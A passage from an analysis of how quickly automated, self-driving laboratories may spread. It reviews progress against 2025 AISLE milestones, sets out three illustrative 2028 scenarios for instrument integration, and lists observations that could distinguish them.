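| Knowledge shared across facilities | Open | 2028 |
| National education consortium | Open | 2027 |

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say the field as a whole moved faster than they had expected. Orchestration and interfaces for agents advanced most, helped by better models and convergence on common protocols. Data management, education and the links between institutions advanced least, because they depend on coordination that "no single model improvement can supply".

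This is some evidence that forecasts based on AI ability should allow extra time for adoption across laboratories, but it doesn't show how much. The same people set and scored the milestones, and they call the scores provisional. "Partly achieved" has no threshold, so common interfaces could earn that score whether ten laboratories used them or a thousand. A year is also a short time for institutions to reach agreement. The national framework is still incomplete, but federal programmes have begun to build parts of it.

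As the rewritten milestone shows, the AISLE researchers were right in 2025 that agents would need standard interfaces but wrong about which protocols they would use. Forecasts of a result, such as how many hours a new laboratory needs to connect its instruments, will probably stay useful longer than forecasts of a named standard's adoption.

### Three scenarios for 2028

Integration could stay slow, coding agents could make it cheap, or it could matter less because scientists send their work to central facilities. The figures below are invented to show how these scenarios differ and are not estimates of how large the changes will be. They start from 100 self-driving laboratories that each run 10,000 experiments a year.

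| | Laboratories | Experiments per year | Fields covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 1 million | 10 |
| 2028, integration stays slow | 150 | 1.8 million | 12 |
| 2028, agents make it cheap | 1,000 | 4 million | 40 |
| 2028, central facilities avoid it | 110 | 4 million | 15 |

If integration stays slow, most new automated laboratories will belong to groups that can afford engineers or copy an existing set-up. Output will grow mainly because established laboratories run more reliably and for longer each day. In this scenario, they average 12,000 experiments a year. Better planners will make these experiments more useful but won't help groups that have no automated equipment. Few new fields will adopt automation, because setting up a new kind of experiment will still take months.

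If agents make integration cheap, the number of automated laboratories should rise most. Many will be small groups that connect instruments they already own, so the average laboratory in this scenario runs only 4,000 experiments a year. Automation should also spread to more fields, because a procedure that a group runs only a few hundred times becomes worth automating. The main risk is that laboratories will use private drivers and end up with four times as much data that they can't easily combine.

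In the central scenario, ten new facilities each run 300,000 experiments a year, and the 100 older laboratories continue as before. That rate is demanding, because Ginkgo's campaign with OpenAI ran at about 60,000 experiments a year, and each facility would have to run the equivalent of five such campaigns at once. Central facilities mostly suit standard work, so they will add only a few fields.

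The last two scenarios produce the same number of experiments for different reasons, so we couldn't tell from a rise in total throughput whether laboratories had become easier to connect. Throughput wouldn't measure scientific progress either. If experiments increase fourfold but the capacity to check results only doubles, useful output is 2.7 times as high under the weak-link formula with two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5.

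#### What to look for

By the end of 2028, several observations could help tell the scenarios apart.

| Observation | Integration stays slow | Agents make it cheap | Central facilities avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time an ordinary group needs to connect common instruments | Weeks or months | Hours or days | Any, since customers don't connect them |
| Who publishes automated experiments | Groups with their own engineers | Many small groups without engineers | Customers of a few facilities |
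| Share of experiments run at the ten largest sites | Changes little | Falls | Rises sharply |
| Procedures that change every few weeks | Mostly done by hand | Often automated | Mostly done by hand |

The share of experiments run at the ten largest sites is probably the easiest way to distinguish the last two scenarios. In the invented figures, it rises from 10% to 75% with central facilities, but falls to about 1% with cheap integration if the laboratories are all the same size. Somebody would have to collect the real numbers, and companies that build laboratories for their own use may not publish theirs.

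The most useful evidence on how long it takes to connect instruments would come from groups that had no help from an AI developer or a manufacturer. These groups should record the hours spent on drivers separately from those spent on calibration and repeat tests. If writing drivers takes a day but getting trustworthy results still takes five months, agents will have made integration quick without making methods spread much faster.

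The NSF-funded network of programmable cloud laboratories could provide a direct test, because its nodes must offer open interfaces. By mid-2028, AISLE's target date for complete workflows across institutions, two nodes with different equipment should be able to run the same assay and compare the results. If the transfer takes months of software work, integration is still slow. If the assay runs within days but the two EC50s differ by 30%, the limiting factor is the physical work or the calibration.

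The network also combines two of the scenarios, because its nodes are shared facilities that must be compatible with one another. Easier integration would also help central facilities, since they have the most instruments to connect. Small laboratories and large facilities could therefore well both grow, and the share of experiments at the largest sites might then hardly change.

The strongest evidence against the interoperability position would be a sharp fall in integration time with little growth in the number of laboratories or fields using automation. If ordinary groups could connect their instruments in a day by 2027 and most still chose not to automate by the end of 2028, the cost of machines, the difficulty of bench work or a lack of demand would better explain the slow spread. If many groups did automate, whether through a common standard or private drivers written by agents, that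 would show that integration had been holding them back. But only widespread use of a standard would suggest that agreement between manufacturers was the remedy.
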